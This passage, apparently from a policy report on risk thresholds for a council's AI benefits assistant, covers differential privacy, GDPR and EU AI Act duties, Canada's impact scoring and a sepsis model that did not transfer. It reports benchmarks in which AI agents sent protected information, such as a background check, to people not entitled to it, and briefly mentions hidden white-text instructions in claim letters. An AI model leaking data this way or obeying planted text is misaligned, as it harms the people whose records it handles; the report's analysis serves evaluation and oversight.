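Differential privacy gives a mathematical limit that holds against every attack, including ones nobody has invented. The developer adds random noise during training so that no one person's data can change the result much. Let *D* and *D*′ be two datasets that differ only in whether they include one person, and let *M* be the training procedure. The guarantee is that, for any set of possible results *S*,

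Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*].

Smaller values of ε (epsilon) give stronger protection. Whatever the attacker sees is at most e^ε times as likely if the person is in the data as if they are not. By Bayes' rule, the attacker's odds that the person is in the data can therefore rise by at most the same factor. If ε = 1 and the odds start even, they can rise to at most about 2.718 to 1, which is a probability of about 73 per cent.

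| ε | Highest probability of membership, starting from 50% | Highest probability, starting from 1% | Most training records an attack can identify at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 95% | 17% | 20% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 97% | Almost all |

Under differential privacy with ε = 1, an attack could not identify as many as 7.5 per cent of training records at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. At ε = 8, the guarantee rules out almost nothing, although a real attack may identify far fewer records than the limit allows. A provider that advertises "differential privacy" without giving ε has told the council very little. Many practical versions also allow a small probability, δ, that the guarantee fails, so the council should ask for δ too.

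The council also has to ask what counts as one person's data. If the provider protects each letter separately with ε = 1 and a claimant has ten letters in the data, the guarantee for the claimant is only ε = 10. The noise also reduces accuracy, most of all for rare cases such as unusual illnesses. GAO's experts, including Cynthia Dwork, a co-inventor of differential privacy, recommended such tools but noted this tension between privacy and usefulness.

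### Agents that can open records

None of these training measures covers leaks of records that an assistant reads while it works. In *AgentCIScope*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 12 agents for such leaks on 936 invented office tasks across 11 applications, such as email, calendars and shared documents. In one task, a recruiter asks for an update on a candidate, and the agent sends the hiring manager a sensitive background check it found while handling the request.

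The agents completed at least 93.8 per cent of the tasks, but in 32.5 to 94.4 per cent of tasks they sent protected information to someone who should not have received it on their first attempt. The lowest rate came from Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software. In another framework, OpenClaw, the same model leaked information in 43.6 per cent of tasks. The council should test the complete assistant because a good result for the underlying model may not carry over to it.

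The agents leaked 17.1 per cent of credit-card details and 29.4 per cent of US social security numbers, but 84.7 per cent of personal preferences. They also protected medical information better than general personal information. This pattern is worrying for data that is sensitive only because of what can be inferred from it, such as taxi fares to a dialysis clinic, because it doesn't look confidential.

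These figures overstate how often agents leak in ordinary work. Guo and colleagues wrote instructions that tempted agents to include too much, and kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked. They also did not show the agents the rules on who could receive what. The results are useful for comparing systems and finding weaknesses, but the council still needs a random sample of its own claims to estimate its leak rate.

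Repeating a task reveals some leaks that a single run misses. Over five runs, the share of tasks with at least one leak rose from 32.5 to 46.0 per cent for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code. If the runs had been independent, the share would have reached about 86 per cent. The same tasks evidently tend to leak each time, so the council learns much less from five runs on one claim than from one run on each of five claims.

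A limit on leaks should come with a limit on omissions. *CI-Work* (2026) reports that models acting as workplace agents broke privacy norms in 15.8 to 50.9 per cent of cases. Models that conveyed more of the necessary information tended to leak more, with a correlation of 0.40. An assistant summarising disability claims would pass a test for leaks if it left out every medical detail, but caseworkers would then decide the claims without the facts they need.

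Even together, these measures have gaps. Two summaries that are harmless separately might reveal a diagnosis when read together. *PrivacyFlow* points out that PiSAs, a benchmark for systems with several users, evaluates each task in isolation and so does not measure leaks across tasks. Differential privacy does not prevent inferences from general patterns either. If a model has learned that doctors prescribe a certain drug only for HIV, it can reveal a claimant's HIV status from her prescription even though her data was never used in training. Privacy scores also do not show whether the council should have collected the records or whether the fraud team will ask for them next year.

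### The GDPR's legal stop

Article 35 of the GDPR addresses whether to collect the data by requiring a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before any processing of personal data that is likely to pose a high risk to people. The duty falls on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, which here is the council. A DPIA is always required for large-scale processing of special-category data or criminal records, for large-scale monitoring of public places, and for extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to legal or similarly significant decisions.

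The assessment must describe the processing and its purpose, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people and set out the safeguards. A project can fail the necessity test even if it would pass every measurement. If the one-page form works as well as the full medical record, the council does not need the record, even if the assistant rarely leaks data. The controller must also ask its data protection officer for advice, if it has one, seek the views of the people affected where appropriate, and review the assessment when the risk changes.

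Article 36 then works as a stop condition. It requires the controller to consult the data protection regulator before processing if the DPIA shows that the risk would be high if the controller took no steps to reduce it. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Prior Consultation* explains that in practice the duty applies when high residual risks remain after safeguards, although the literal wording could also cover projects whose safeguards deal with the risk. Greece's regulator, the HDPA, likewise requires a detailed description of those residual risks and their potential consequences.

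If the regulator thinks the project would break the law, it has up to eight weeks to give written advice. It can add six weeks for a complex case and pause the deadline while it waits for information. It may also use any of its usual powers, including banning the processing. *Data protection impact assessment and prior consultation* sets out the same basic duty in British law, with the Information Commissioner as regulator. A council that signs its contract before the consultation could spend more than three months paying for an assistant it cannot yet use.

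Consultation is weaker than a requirement for approval. The GDPR lets EU countries require prior authorisation for tasks in the public interest, including social protection and public health, so a benefits office might need permission in one country but only have to consult in another. The controller also decides whether its own residual risk is high, and the GDPR sets no numerical threshold for "high". An organisation that rates the risk "medium" avoids consultation unless someone challenges its assessment. The council can make this harder by defining "high" before the trial, for example as an upper bound on the disclosure rate that exceeds 0.02 per cent.

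EU regulators are trying to make data protection impact assessments (DPIAs) more consistent. The European Data Protection Board, which brings them together, adopted a draft form for public consultation in March 2026. The form, *Template for Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2026), has separate entries for the data, the purposes and any secondary uses. The European Commission has also proposed EU-wide lists of processing that does and does not require a DPIA, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws*. The campaign group EDRi (2026) warned that wider exemptions could reduce the role of prior consultation and leave more of the judgement to the organisations themselves.

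The proposal is part of a wider revision of the GDPR. Newman (2025), in *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*, reported that the Commission dropped a draft change to the treatment of special-category data before it published the proposal. White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reported that EU governments agreed their position in October 2026 and want to keep the current definition of personal data. They still have to negotiate the revision with the European Parliament.

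### Gaps in US guidance

The United States has no comprehensive privacy law. Federal agencies must complete a privacy impact assessment before they develop or buy technology that handles identifiable information, and the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issues guidance on their use of AI. In a March 2026 report, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) compared that guidance with the 10 privacy risks and 13 risk-management challenges its experts had named. GAO judged that OMB could reasonably address 10 of the challenges, and found that the guidance fully addressed two of these and partly addressed the other eight.

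OMB fully addressed two issues, staff skills and the ability to use AI with privacy protections on a larger scale. Its guidance did not specify any privacy risks for agencies to consider, standard measures of AI's effect on privacy, specific tools for protecting sensitive data, or factors for weighing privacy against performance. An agency that wanted to limit disclosures would have to choose both the measure and the limit.

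GAO recommended that OMB give examples of known privacy risks, and that it issue guidance or help agencies share information on the eight partly addressed challenges. OMB did not comment. GAO compared documents, so its findings don't show how well individual agencies protect data. One gap is that OMB tells agencies to test AI before they deploy it, but does not explain how to avoid exposing sensitive data during testing. The experts noted that evaluating a model without such data can be difficult.

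### Testing for bias with sensitive data

That difficulty is greatest in tests for bias. To test whether the assistant misses urgent claims from one ethnic group more often than from others, the council would need enough urgent claims from each group and a record of each claimant's ethnicity. If it never records ethnicity, to protect privacy, it cannot run the test directly, and a harmful difference could go unnoticed for years.

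Until July 2026, the EU AI Act gave only providers of high-risk systems a specific legal basis for using special-category data to detect and correct bias. An amendment moved this rule to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers and to providers of other AI systems and models. The European Union explains in a recital that deployers can also cause bias, for example with tools that assess applications for public permits or licences.

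The amendment widened who may use the data but kept the strict test for when they may. The Commission had proposed a looser standard. In January 2026 the EU's data protection bodies recommended that the processing remain strictly necessary, according to the National Law Review, and lawmakers restored that requirement, as the law firm Cooley reports. An organisation must now meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work for the purpose.
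- Technical limits prevent reuse, and state-of-the-art security and privacy measures protect the data.
- Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
- No other party receives or accesses the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data would not do.

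If the council were in the EU, it would therefore have to consider synthetic claims first. It could submit pairs of invented claims that differ only in details suggesting the claimant's ethnicity, and compare the flags. A difference would reveal a problem without using anyone's real data. If the council found no difference, the assistant might still do worse on real claims, where the groups may also differ in how they write or which documents they attach. That possibility would help the council argue that it needs real data.

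The ban on access by other parties appears to prevent the council from sending the claimants' ethnic data to the provider, so the council would probably have to run the test itself and report only the results. Once it has corrected a bias and deleted the data, as the deletion rule requires, it would have to collect the data again, with a new justification, to repeat the test on the next update. It should plan for this before the first test, for example by arranging to keep the overall miss rate for each group, which is not personal data if the groups are large enough.

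Article 4a permits deployers to test for bias but does not oblige them to. An organisation could therefore avoid the sensitive data, skip the test and present both choices as respect for privacy. The council can prevent this by making a missing bias test a stop condition. The release review would then require either a result for each group named in advance or a waiver explaining why no test was done.

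## How should thresholds change with the organisation and the setting?

An error rate that is acceptable for one organisation may be too high for another, even with the same software and the same kind of data. Suppose a neighbouring council buys the benefits assistant but has one caseworker for urgent claims, no hardship fund and poorer claimants. Its managers should not copy the first council's limits, because those depend on the first council's claimants and staff.

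### The same error in two offices

The council put the average cost of a missed urgent claim at £2,000, but the harm varies between claimants. A tenant with savings can cover three weeks' rent, while one without may lose the flat, and someone who relies on an oxygen machine may die if the power company cuts off their electricity. If a miss costs £4,000 on average in the neighbouring council's area, that council's break-even rate is 0.1 per cent of all claims, half the first council's.

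When more people are affected, the break-even rate stays the same, because benefits and harms grow together, but more can go wrong at once. At a rate of 0.1 per cent, a national agency with 500,000 claims a week would miss 500 urgent ones. A faulty update could add thousands more in a day, and nobody has emergency accommodation for that many households. The agency should therefore cap the number of misses as well as the rate, and introduce the assistant one office at a time. It can test the assistant sooner than a small council can, because it would receive within hours the 300 urgent claims needed to test a 1 per cent limit, while the council could wait months for them.

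Some organisations can also reverse errors that others can't. The first council's hardship fund can pay a landlord the same day. If staff find a share *d* of misses in time and each repair costs *R*, the average cost of a miss is *dR* + (1 − *d*)*L*. If they find three-quarters in time and each repair costs £200, the average cost falls from £2,000 to £650, and the break-even rate rises from 0.2 to about 0.6 per cent. The neighbour has no fund, so it cannot use the higher rate.

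The council should not claim it either until it has planted some missed claims and timed how long staff take to find them. Complaints are a poor substitute for this test, because a claimant who has never heard of the urgency flag is unlikely to complain that it failed.

Autonomy matters most where a mistake is hard to undo, so some organisations automate only favourable decisions. Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, examined a Canadian system that sorts visitor visa applications. It can find an applicant eligible by itself, but officers make every refusal. This prevents automatic refusals, but applications that need an officer still have to wait for one. The council's flag also leaves people waiting, because every claim it moves up the queue delays others. That delay may be a few hours in an office with spare staff, but it could be a week in the neighbour's office.

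Current practice also differs between councils. If the neighbour's caseworkers miss 10 per cent of urgent claims and the first council's miss 2 per cent, an assistant that misses 4 per cent would help the neighbour's claimants but harm the first council's. But the neighbour may be missing so many because it has two unfilled posts, so it should also compare the assistant with the staff it could hire for the same money.

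In *When Not to Automate*, Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), of the AI laboratory at the bank Santander, try to turn such differences into a decision procedure. The first test is whether automating a role would bring a net benefit of at least 15 per cent. Four more tests, each scored from 0 to 1, cover the loss of staff's unwritten knowledge, the loss of resilience, exposure to regulation and damage to public trust. A score of 0.70 or more means people keep the role or share it with the system. One part of the regulatory score is multiplied by a country factor between 0.8 and 1.2, so a bank might automate a role in one country and keep a human supervisor for it in another.

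The laboratory's staff chose the weights by consensus and applied the procedure to stylised roles, so there is no evidence yet that the roles it clears turn out well. Its composite scores can also hide a serious weakness. In one example, a loan-approval role passes on resilience with a score of about 0.61, even though it has no manual fallback and three other systems depend on it. An organisation that cannot work without the system for a day should make that a separate stop condition.

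A more useful idea in the procedure is to give approvals an expiry date. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues assume that staff knowledge fades and regulation tightens each year, and they project the scores forward. A role with a regulatory score of 0.62 today would reach 0.77 in three years, so its approval includes a compulsory review at that point. The yearly rates are guesses, but the council has a similar reason to set a date, because caseworkers who rely on flags for three years may no longer be able to find urgent claims without them.

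### When most flags are wrong

Staff time for checking depends heavily on how common urgent claims are. Suppose the provider sells a cheaper version of the urgency flag. It flags 80 per cent of urgent claims (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 90 per cent of the others unflagged (its specificity). If a share *π* of claims is urgent, the share of flags that are right is

0.8*π* / (0.8*π* + 0.1(1 − *π*)).

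For 1,000 claims, this gives:

| Urgent claims | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right | Urgent claims not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (one in ten) | 80 | 90 | 47% | 20 |
| 50 (one in 20, as in the council's trial) | 40 | 95 | 30% | 10 |
| 10 (one in a hundred) | 8 | 99 | 7.5% | 2 |

The software is equally accurate in every row. Most flags in the last row are false because nearly all the claims there should not be flagged.

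Suppose the neighbour is in the last row, with 1,000 claims a week, because it puts routine annual renewals through the same system. Its caseworker confirms each flag before the claim moves up the queue, so that false flags don't delay other people. She has seven hours a week for this and needs ten minutes per flag, so she can check 42 of the 107 flags that arrive. If she takes them in order, she reaches about three of the eight flagged urgent claims. The assistant missed another two, so about seven of the ten urgent claims stay in the ordinary queue, rather than the two a manager would expect from the brochure's 80 per cent figure alone.

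She could check all 107 by spending less than four minutes on each. After a month in which 12 of every 13 flags were wrong, she might well start dismissing them at a glance. The neighbour would still formally have a human check, but it would no longer reduce the residual risk, and the release review should not count it as a safeguard.

The neighbour can instead calculate the specificity it needs from the number of flags its caseworker can handle. If that number is 42 and eight flags are right, at most 34 can be wrong. That is 3.4 per cent of the 990 non-urgent claims, so the flag needs a specificity of at least 96.6 per cent at the same sensitivity. The neighbour could also find 18 hours of staff time a week, or exclude renewals. If 900 of the claims are renewals and none is urgent, the assistant would produce only about 17 flags on the remaining 100 claims, which would take less than three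 hours to handle. Whichever option it chooses, it should base its stop condition on the busiest week of the year, since a caseworker who copes in June may be overwhelmed in December.

Regulators have begun to look at whether human checks work. The supervisor of data protection in the EU's own institutions, the EDPS (2026), says that how well oversight works depends significantly on how an organisation designs and carries it out, and wants more formal and fail-safe processes where the risk is high. Britain's regulator, the ICO (2026), cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The Dutch regulator wants assessors to consider all relevant factors, including ones the algorithm never received, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). A caseworker who has only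 four minutes and a summary cannot consider all of those factors.

### A sepsis model that did not transfer

The table assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same everywhere. The best-known case where performance did not carry over to new settings is a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, which makes patient-record software for many US hospitals, supplied the model, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

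*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the scores from Epic's model against the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays, or 7 per cent. The model's AUC was 0.63 at Michigan, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported (guessing gives 0.5).

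At the alert level the hospital used, the model had a sensitivity of 33 per cent and a specificity of 83 per cent. It would have raised an alert in 18 per cent of all stays, and the patient had sepsis in only 12 per cent of those. It missed 1,709 cases of sepsis. Clinicians were already treating many of the cases it caught. Only 183 of the patients with sepsis it identified, 7 per cent of all patients with sepsis, had not received antibiotics in time.

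Part of the gap may come from definitions, since Wong and colleagues defined sepsis differently from Epic's developers. They also studied only one hospital system. Epic objected that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. This supports local testing, because a hospital that relied on the reported figures would not have known how much tuning the model needed. Lyons, Hofford and colleagues (2023) later found that the model's performance varied among nine hospitals in a single network, so results from one hospital may not apply to another, even within the same network.

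Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, found that the model had an AUC of 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When they also left out predictions made after clinicians had recognised the illness, the model did no better than chance. Its accuracy had apparently come from signs that clinicians already suspected sepsis, such as the tests they ordered. The council could similarly overestimate the accuracy of the urgency flag by testing it on old files that already contain a caseworker's note about an eviction.

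In 2022 Epic began advising hospitals to train the model on their own data before using it. Many hospitals still do not test such tools locally. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) used a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals and found that about 65 per cent used predictive models. Of those, 61 per cent had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients and 44 per cent had checked for bias. Since January 2025 a US rule has required makers of certified record software to give users information about the predictive tools they supply, including any external validation. The rule does not require hospitals to run their own tests, and in December 2025 the health department proposed dropping the information requirement.

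### Canada's impact score

Canada's federal government adjusts safeguards to the setting. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department must complete and publish an impact assessment before it puts an automated decision system into production. The directive also covers systems that only assist a human decision-maker, so a federal version of the council's assistant might well fall under it. According to *SCITUS* (2026), the directive does not apply to provincial governments or to private companies in general.

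The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. Officials give each answer points according to its importance relative to other questions, as Kaye (2024), in *AI Governance on the Ground*, explains. The use of personal data, for instance, adds points. The risk answers can add up to 169 points and the mitigation answers to 77. If a project earns at least 80 per cent of the mitigation points, the tool takes 15 per cent off its risk score. The result, as a percentage of 169, determines one of four levels. Under the 2023 version of the directive, these were the main differences between them:

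| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Typical effects | Reversible and brief | Probably reversible, short-term | Hard to reverse, ongoing | Irreversible, perpetual |
| Outside experts who must review the system | None | At least one | At least one | At least two |
| Final decision | System may decide | System may decide | A person | A person |
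| Staff training | None | Written documentation | Documentation and courses | Repeated courses, with proof of completion |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

Every level also required bias testing, legal advice and a way for people to challenge decisions. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed public notice and staff training at every level, and approval by an assistant deputy minister at Levels I and II, but left the rules on who makes the final decision much as they were. The government amended the directive and the questionnaire on 24 June 2025 to strengthen testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. The type of expert review and the extent of human involvement still depend on the level, according to the questionnaire's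 current page, dated May 2026.

The scheme has two strengths as a set of stop conditions. The law requires a department to complete the assessment, and the department should do so at the start of design and again before launch, to check that the answers still describe the system it built. But no score prohibits a system, so even a project that scores 100 per cent can go ahead if the Treasury Board agrees.

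The score can also understate harm. The sections on the decision and its impact carry 60 points together, and the section on data carries 55. A system that scored the maximum for decision and impact and zero elsewhere would get 36 per cent, which is Level II and does not require a person to make the final decision. No real project would score zero elsewhere, but a system that can ruin someone's life using ordinary data still scores lower than it should. The 15 per cent discount for mitigation can also move a project with 98 risk points from Level III to Level II, where it no longer needs a human decision or the department head's approval.

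Canada's employment department uses a model to find old insurance claims that staff need not recalculate because the result would not change. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* rates it Level I, with 30 risk points, so at the time it did not require expert review, notice to claimants or a human decision. That may be reasonable for a model that mostly saves pointless work, but if it wrongly sets a claim aside, someone might never receive money they are owed, and might not know that a model was involved.

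The visa triage system that Das and colleagues studied was at Level II, and the immigration department rated its effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". Das and colleagues compared the assessment with 3,227 posts on Reddit forums about Canadian immigration, about 5 per cent of which specifically concerned visitor visas. Applicants wrote of processing times of more than a year. One pregnant woman wanted her parents with her for the birth and feared another refusal. The posts suggest that waiting is itself a harm, which a department can easily overlook when only nine of the 65 risk questions ask for a long answer. The posts are not a representative sample, however, and they don't show that the triage system caused any delay.

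Kaye reports that by August 2024 departments had published 22 assessments, nearly half of them from the immigration department. An official who oversees the scheme told her that the assessments had improved over five years but varied in quality. IT departments had often led the early ones, without colleagues who understood the law or the social effects.

### Buying a system nobody can inspect

The Canadian instructions tell a department to choose the lowest-scoring option when it doesn't know the answer to a question. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because an unknown safeguard earns no credit, but it can understate the risk when applied to risk questions. For example, a department that cannot find out whether a supplier's model keeps learning after launch would record less risk than one that knows it does.

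Organisations buy many of their AI systems. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed Canada's first federal AI register, which lists 409 systems at 42 of the more than 200 federal bodies. Outside suppliers built 38.1 per cent of them. The entries rarely explained how staff learn to interpret the output or recognise failures. NIST warns that suppliers may not disclose how they measure risk, and may use measures that don't match the buyer's. It adds that small organisations may face different challenges from large ones, depending on their capabilities and resources.

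A national government can use its buying power to negotiate access to a provider's system. The 2023 version of Canada's directive had departments keep the right to test proprietary systems, and to let outside auditors examine them, when an investigation or court case required it. A council with a dozen caseworkers probably can't negotiate those rights, but it doesn't need the source code to measure a miss rate. It can run its own past claims through the assistant and compare the flags with what happened to the claimants. If the provider refuses to allow this test, the council should treat the refusal as missing evidence and keep the assistant off.

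Sample size is a bigger obstacle. With ten urgent claims a week, the neighbour would need 30 weeks to collect 300. Ten similar councils could do it together in three. But their pooled result would be an average, which could hide a 10 per cent miss rate at one council with unusual claimants if the other nine had no misses. Each council should therefore also test the assistant on about 30 of its own urgent claims. If the assistant misses none, a local miss rate above 10 per cent is unlikely. That is a weak guarantee, but the test would expose a failure as bad as the one at Michigan, where the sepsis model missed two-thirds of cases.

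The contract should also require the provider to give notice before changing the model and to keep the old version running until the council has repeated the test. Otherwise the council's evidence could become out of date without the council knowing.

### Agents that deal with other organisations

An organisation has even less control when its AI agents deal with agents that belong to someone else. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, sorts multi-agent deployments into three tiers by how much governance the agents share. In the first, one organisation governs every agent. In the second, several organisations deploy agents under agreed rules. In the third, agents interact on the open internet with no central authority.

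Reid and colleagues argue that new failures appear at each tier and that the controls move further out of the deploying organisation's reach. The council's assistant would be in the first tier if it passed each summary to another of the council's own agents, and in the second if it asked a housing association's agent whether a tenant faced eviction. The council could measure how often its own agent misreads a reply, but it could not switch off the association's agent or see why that agent gave a wrong answer. In the third tier, claimants' personal agents might send hundreds of follow-up messages a day, each harmless on its own.

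The framework is a selection of risks and controls based on current evidence, with open problems listed for every tier, so it cannot supply failure rates. It does suggest a sensible order of decisions, in which an organisation first identifies the tier, then checks which controls it can operate alone, and only then decides whether to deploy. For the council, one of these controls is the ability to disconnect from the housing association. Staff can test this during the trial by cutting the link for a day and checking whether urgent claims still reach a caseworker. If they don't, the council should not connect the two agents.

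### Who should set the tolerance?

NIST accepts that organisations may have different risk tolerances because of "organizational priorities and resource considerations". Some of the differences between the two councils justify different limits. A missed claim does less harm where a hardship fund can make up the loss, and claimants gain more from an imperfect assistant where the existing service is poor. Claimants could accept both reasons, because both concern what happens to claimants.

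Priorities and resources are a different kind of reason for changing a threshold. If the neighbour tolerates more missed claims because its budget is tight, a resulting eviction is just as bad for the tenant. People with the same needs would have weaker protection on one side of the boundary because of a budget they did not choose. *When Not to Automate* has a related flaw. It counts the impact on customers as part of the bank's regulatory exposure, so the same harm to the same kind of customer can score lower in a country with a lower factor.

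A serious argument for letting the organisation choose its own threshold is that an outside limit of 1 per cent could force the neighbour to reject an assistant that misses 4 per cent and leave its claimants with caseworkers who miss 10 per cent. This argument rests on the claimants' interests, not on the council's readiness to bear risk, so it supports an exception for systems that clearly improve on a bad service, with a date by which the neighbour has to do better. It would not let the neighbour settle for 9 per cent because its managers were comfortable with that.

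Canada's scheme takes some of the choice away from departments, because the questionnaire sets the level and someone more senior than the programme's managers must approve a launch at Levels III and IV. But each department still answers the questions about its own system, and if it answers them badly, visa applicants abroad cannot vote the government out.

It would be fairer if a body outside the project set the maximum harm that any claimant may face, as regulators do for nuclear power. The organisation could then choose a stricter limit and decide how to meet it. If no such body exists, the council can ask a claimants' advice charity to comment on the proposed limit before the trial, and publish the charity's reply beside the limit.

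## What must be shown before release under EU and US government rules?

The European Union and the US government have each set a procedure for AI systems rather than a general limit on the harm a system may do to any one person. From December 2027, EU law will require providers of high-risk systems to decide what risk is acceptable and test against thresholds fixed beforehand. A White House memo already requires US federal agencies to test and assess their riskier systems, and to stop using any system for which a required step was skipped. Both procedures cover only some systems, so classifying a system as low-risk can exempt it.

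### How the EU classifies a use

Under Article 6 of the AI Act, high-risk systems include those that are a safety component of a product, or are themselves a product, if one of the EU's listed product-safety laws requires an outside body to check that product before sale. Software that reads scans inside a medical device is a typical case.

A stand-alone system is high-risk if its use appears in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and courts and elections. The annex lists specific uses within each area. For public benefits, it covers systems that authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential assistance, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim it.

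If the council were in the EU, an assistant that recommended which claims to reject would clearly be on the list. The actual assistant is a harder case because its provider could argue that a flag only changes the order in which caseworkers read claims. But its summaries can also affect eligibility decisions if they leave out something the caseworker needed to know.

Article 6 also exempts listed uses that pose no significant risk of harm, for example because they don't materially influence a decision. The exemption covers narrow procedural tasks, improving work a person has already finished, spotting departures from past decisions, and preparing material for an assessment. Summarising a claim looks like preparation. However, the exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, which means automatically evaluating personal matters such as their health or finances. The urgency flags predict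 whether someone will lose their home, so they probably count as profiling. The provider might therefore avoid the high-risk rules by removing the flags, although they are the feature most likely to help a claimant in trouble.

The provider is the first to decide whether the exemption applies. If it relies on the exemption, it must write down its reasons before it sells the system and show them to the national authority on request. It must show that the system's own task is minor. It cannot do this by pointing to the caseworker's role, because under the Commission's draft guidelines human involvement does not change a system's purpose or area.

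### Article 9 step by step

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage the system's risks throughout its life. The provider first identifies the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights in intended use. It then estimates and evaluates the risks that may arise in intended use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse. For the benefits assistant, a missed eviction notice is a risk of intended use, while a fraud team reading only the summaries is an example of misuse. Once the system is in use, the provider adds any risks that monitoring reveals.

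Next, the provider must eliminate or reduce the risks through design as far as is technically feasible, then add controls for those it cannot eliminate, and then give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. This order prevents a provider from using the manual to make up for a poor design. For example, if claimants can hide instructions in white text, the provider should remove invisible text before the model reads the letter, rather than ask caseworkers to look out for it.

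The provider must then be able to judge the remaining risk acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. This closely follows the medical-device standard, which also requires a separate judgement about overall risk. The provider must also consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups.

The provider tests the system alongside these steps to help choose its safeguards, and must do so before the system goes on sale or into use. It must test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. This is stricter than NIST's framework, under which an organisation can measure first and set its tolerance afterwards.

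The Act does not define "probabilistic threshold" or set a confidence level or sample size. A miss rate below 1 per cent, shown with 95 per cent confidence, would be a sensible reading. But a provider might test 50 urgent claims, find no misses and declare that it had met a 1 per cent limit, although that result is compatible with a true rate of 5.8 per cent. Article 9 also does not require the provider to base the threshold on the harm that failures would cause, so a provider that knows from development that its assistant misses about 4 per cent of urgent claims could set the threshold at 5 per cent the day before the formal test.

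For most stand-alone systems, the provider checks its own compliance, with biometric systems as the main exception. No one outside the company has to review a limit chosen this way before release, even though an outsider might object to it. National market surveillance authorities can ask for the records later.

Article 9 also covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. The provider cannot shorten the three weeks that an unflagged claim waits in the council's queue, so the deployer has to assess the risk from that delay.

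### The deployer's assessment

Under Article 27, some deployers must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a stand-alone high-risk system. The duty applies to public bodies, to private organisations that provide public services, and to organisations that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt. The assessment has six parts:

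- the process in which the deployer will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- which people and groups the use is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to them
- the arrangements for human oversight
- what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain

The deployer must update the assessment when any of this changes, and must send the results to the market surveillance authority. On 16 November 2026 the European Commission published a draft form, open for comment until 15 January 2027, according to its *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. It also invited deployers to try the form on one of their own systems. Deployers will have to use the form once it is final.

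Article 27 sets no threshold that the assessment must meet, and the authority does not have to approve it. A council could report that the assistant will probably cause some evictions, submit the form and launch the next day. The GDPR is stricter, because a controller left with a high residual risk must consult the data protection regulator and wait. Still, a council that had recorded the risk would find it hard to claim later that nobody could have foreseen it.

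The last part of the assessment is a natural place for a stop condition, such as "The office switches off the flags if caseworkers find more than two missed urgent claims in a month." A vaguer entry, such as "Managers will review any problems", would also fill the space. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation helps to produce, reports that a guide from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the Danish Institute for Human Rights treats the assessment as a milestone in the decision to deploy. The guide also recommends involving the people who may be affected or their representatives, which Article 27 does not require.

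### Why the EU postponed the rules

The high-risk rules were due to apply to stand-alone systems on 2 August 2026 and to systems embedded in regulated products a year later. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. EU governments gave final approval only about five weeks before the original August 2026 deadline, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported.

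Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. Providers do not have to follow the standards, but if the EU lists one in its Official Journal, a system that conforms to it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. The Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for the AI standards in May 2023. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, records that they missed the first deadline of April 2025 and an extended deadline of August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

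Before the new dates take effect, a company can sell a benefits assistant in the EU without complying with Article 9 of the AI Act. The GDPR and the Act's bans on certain practices still apply.

### A draft standard with no acceptable level

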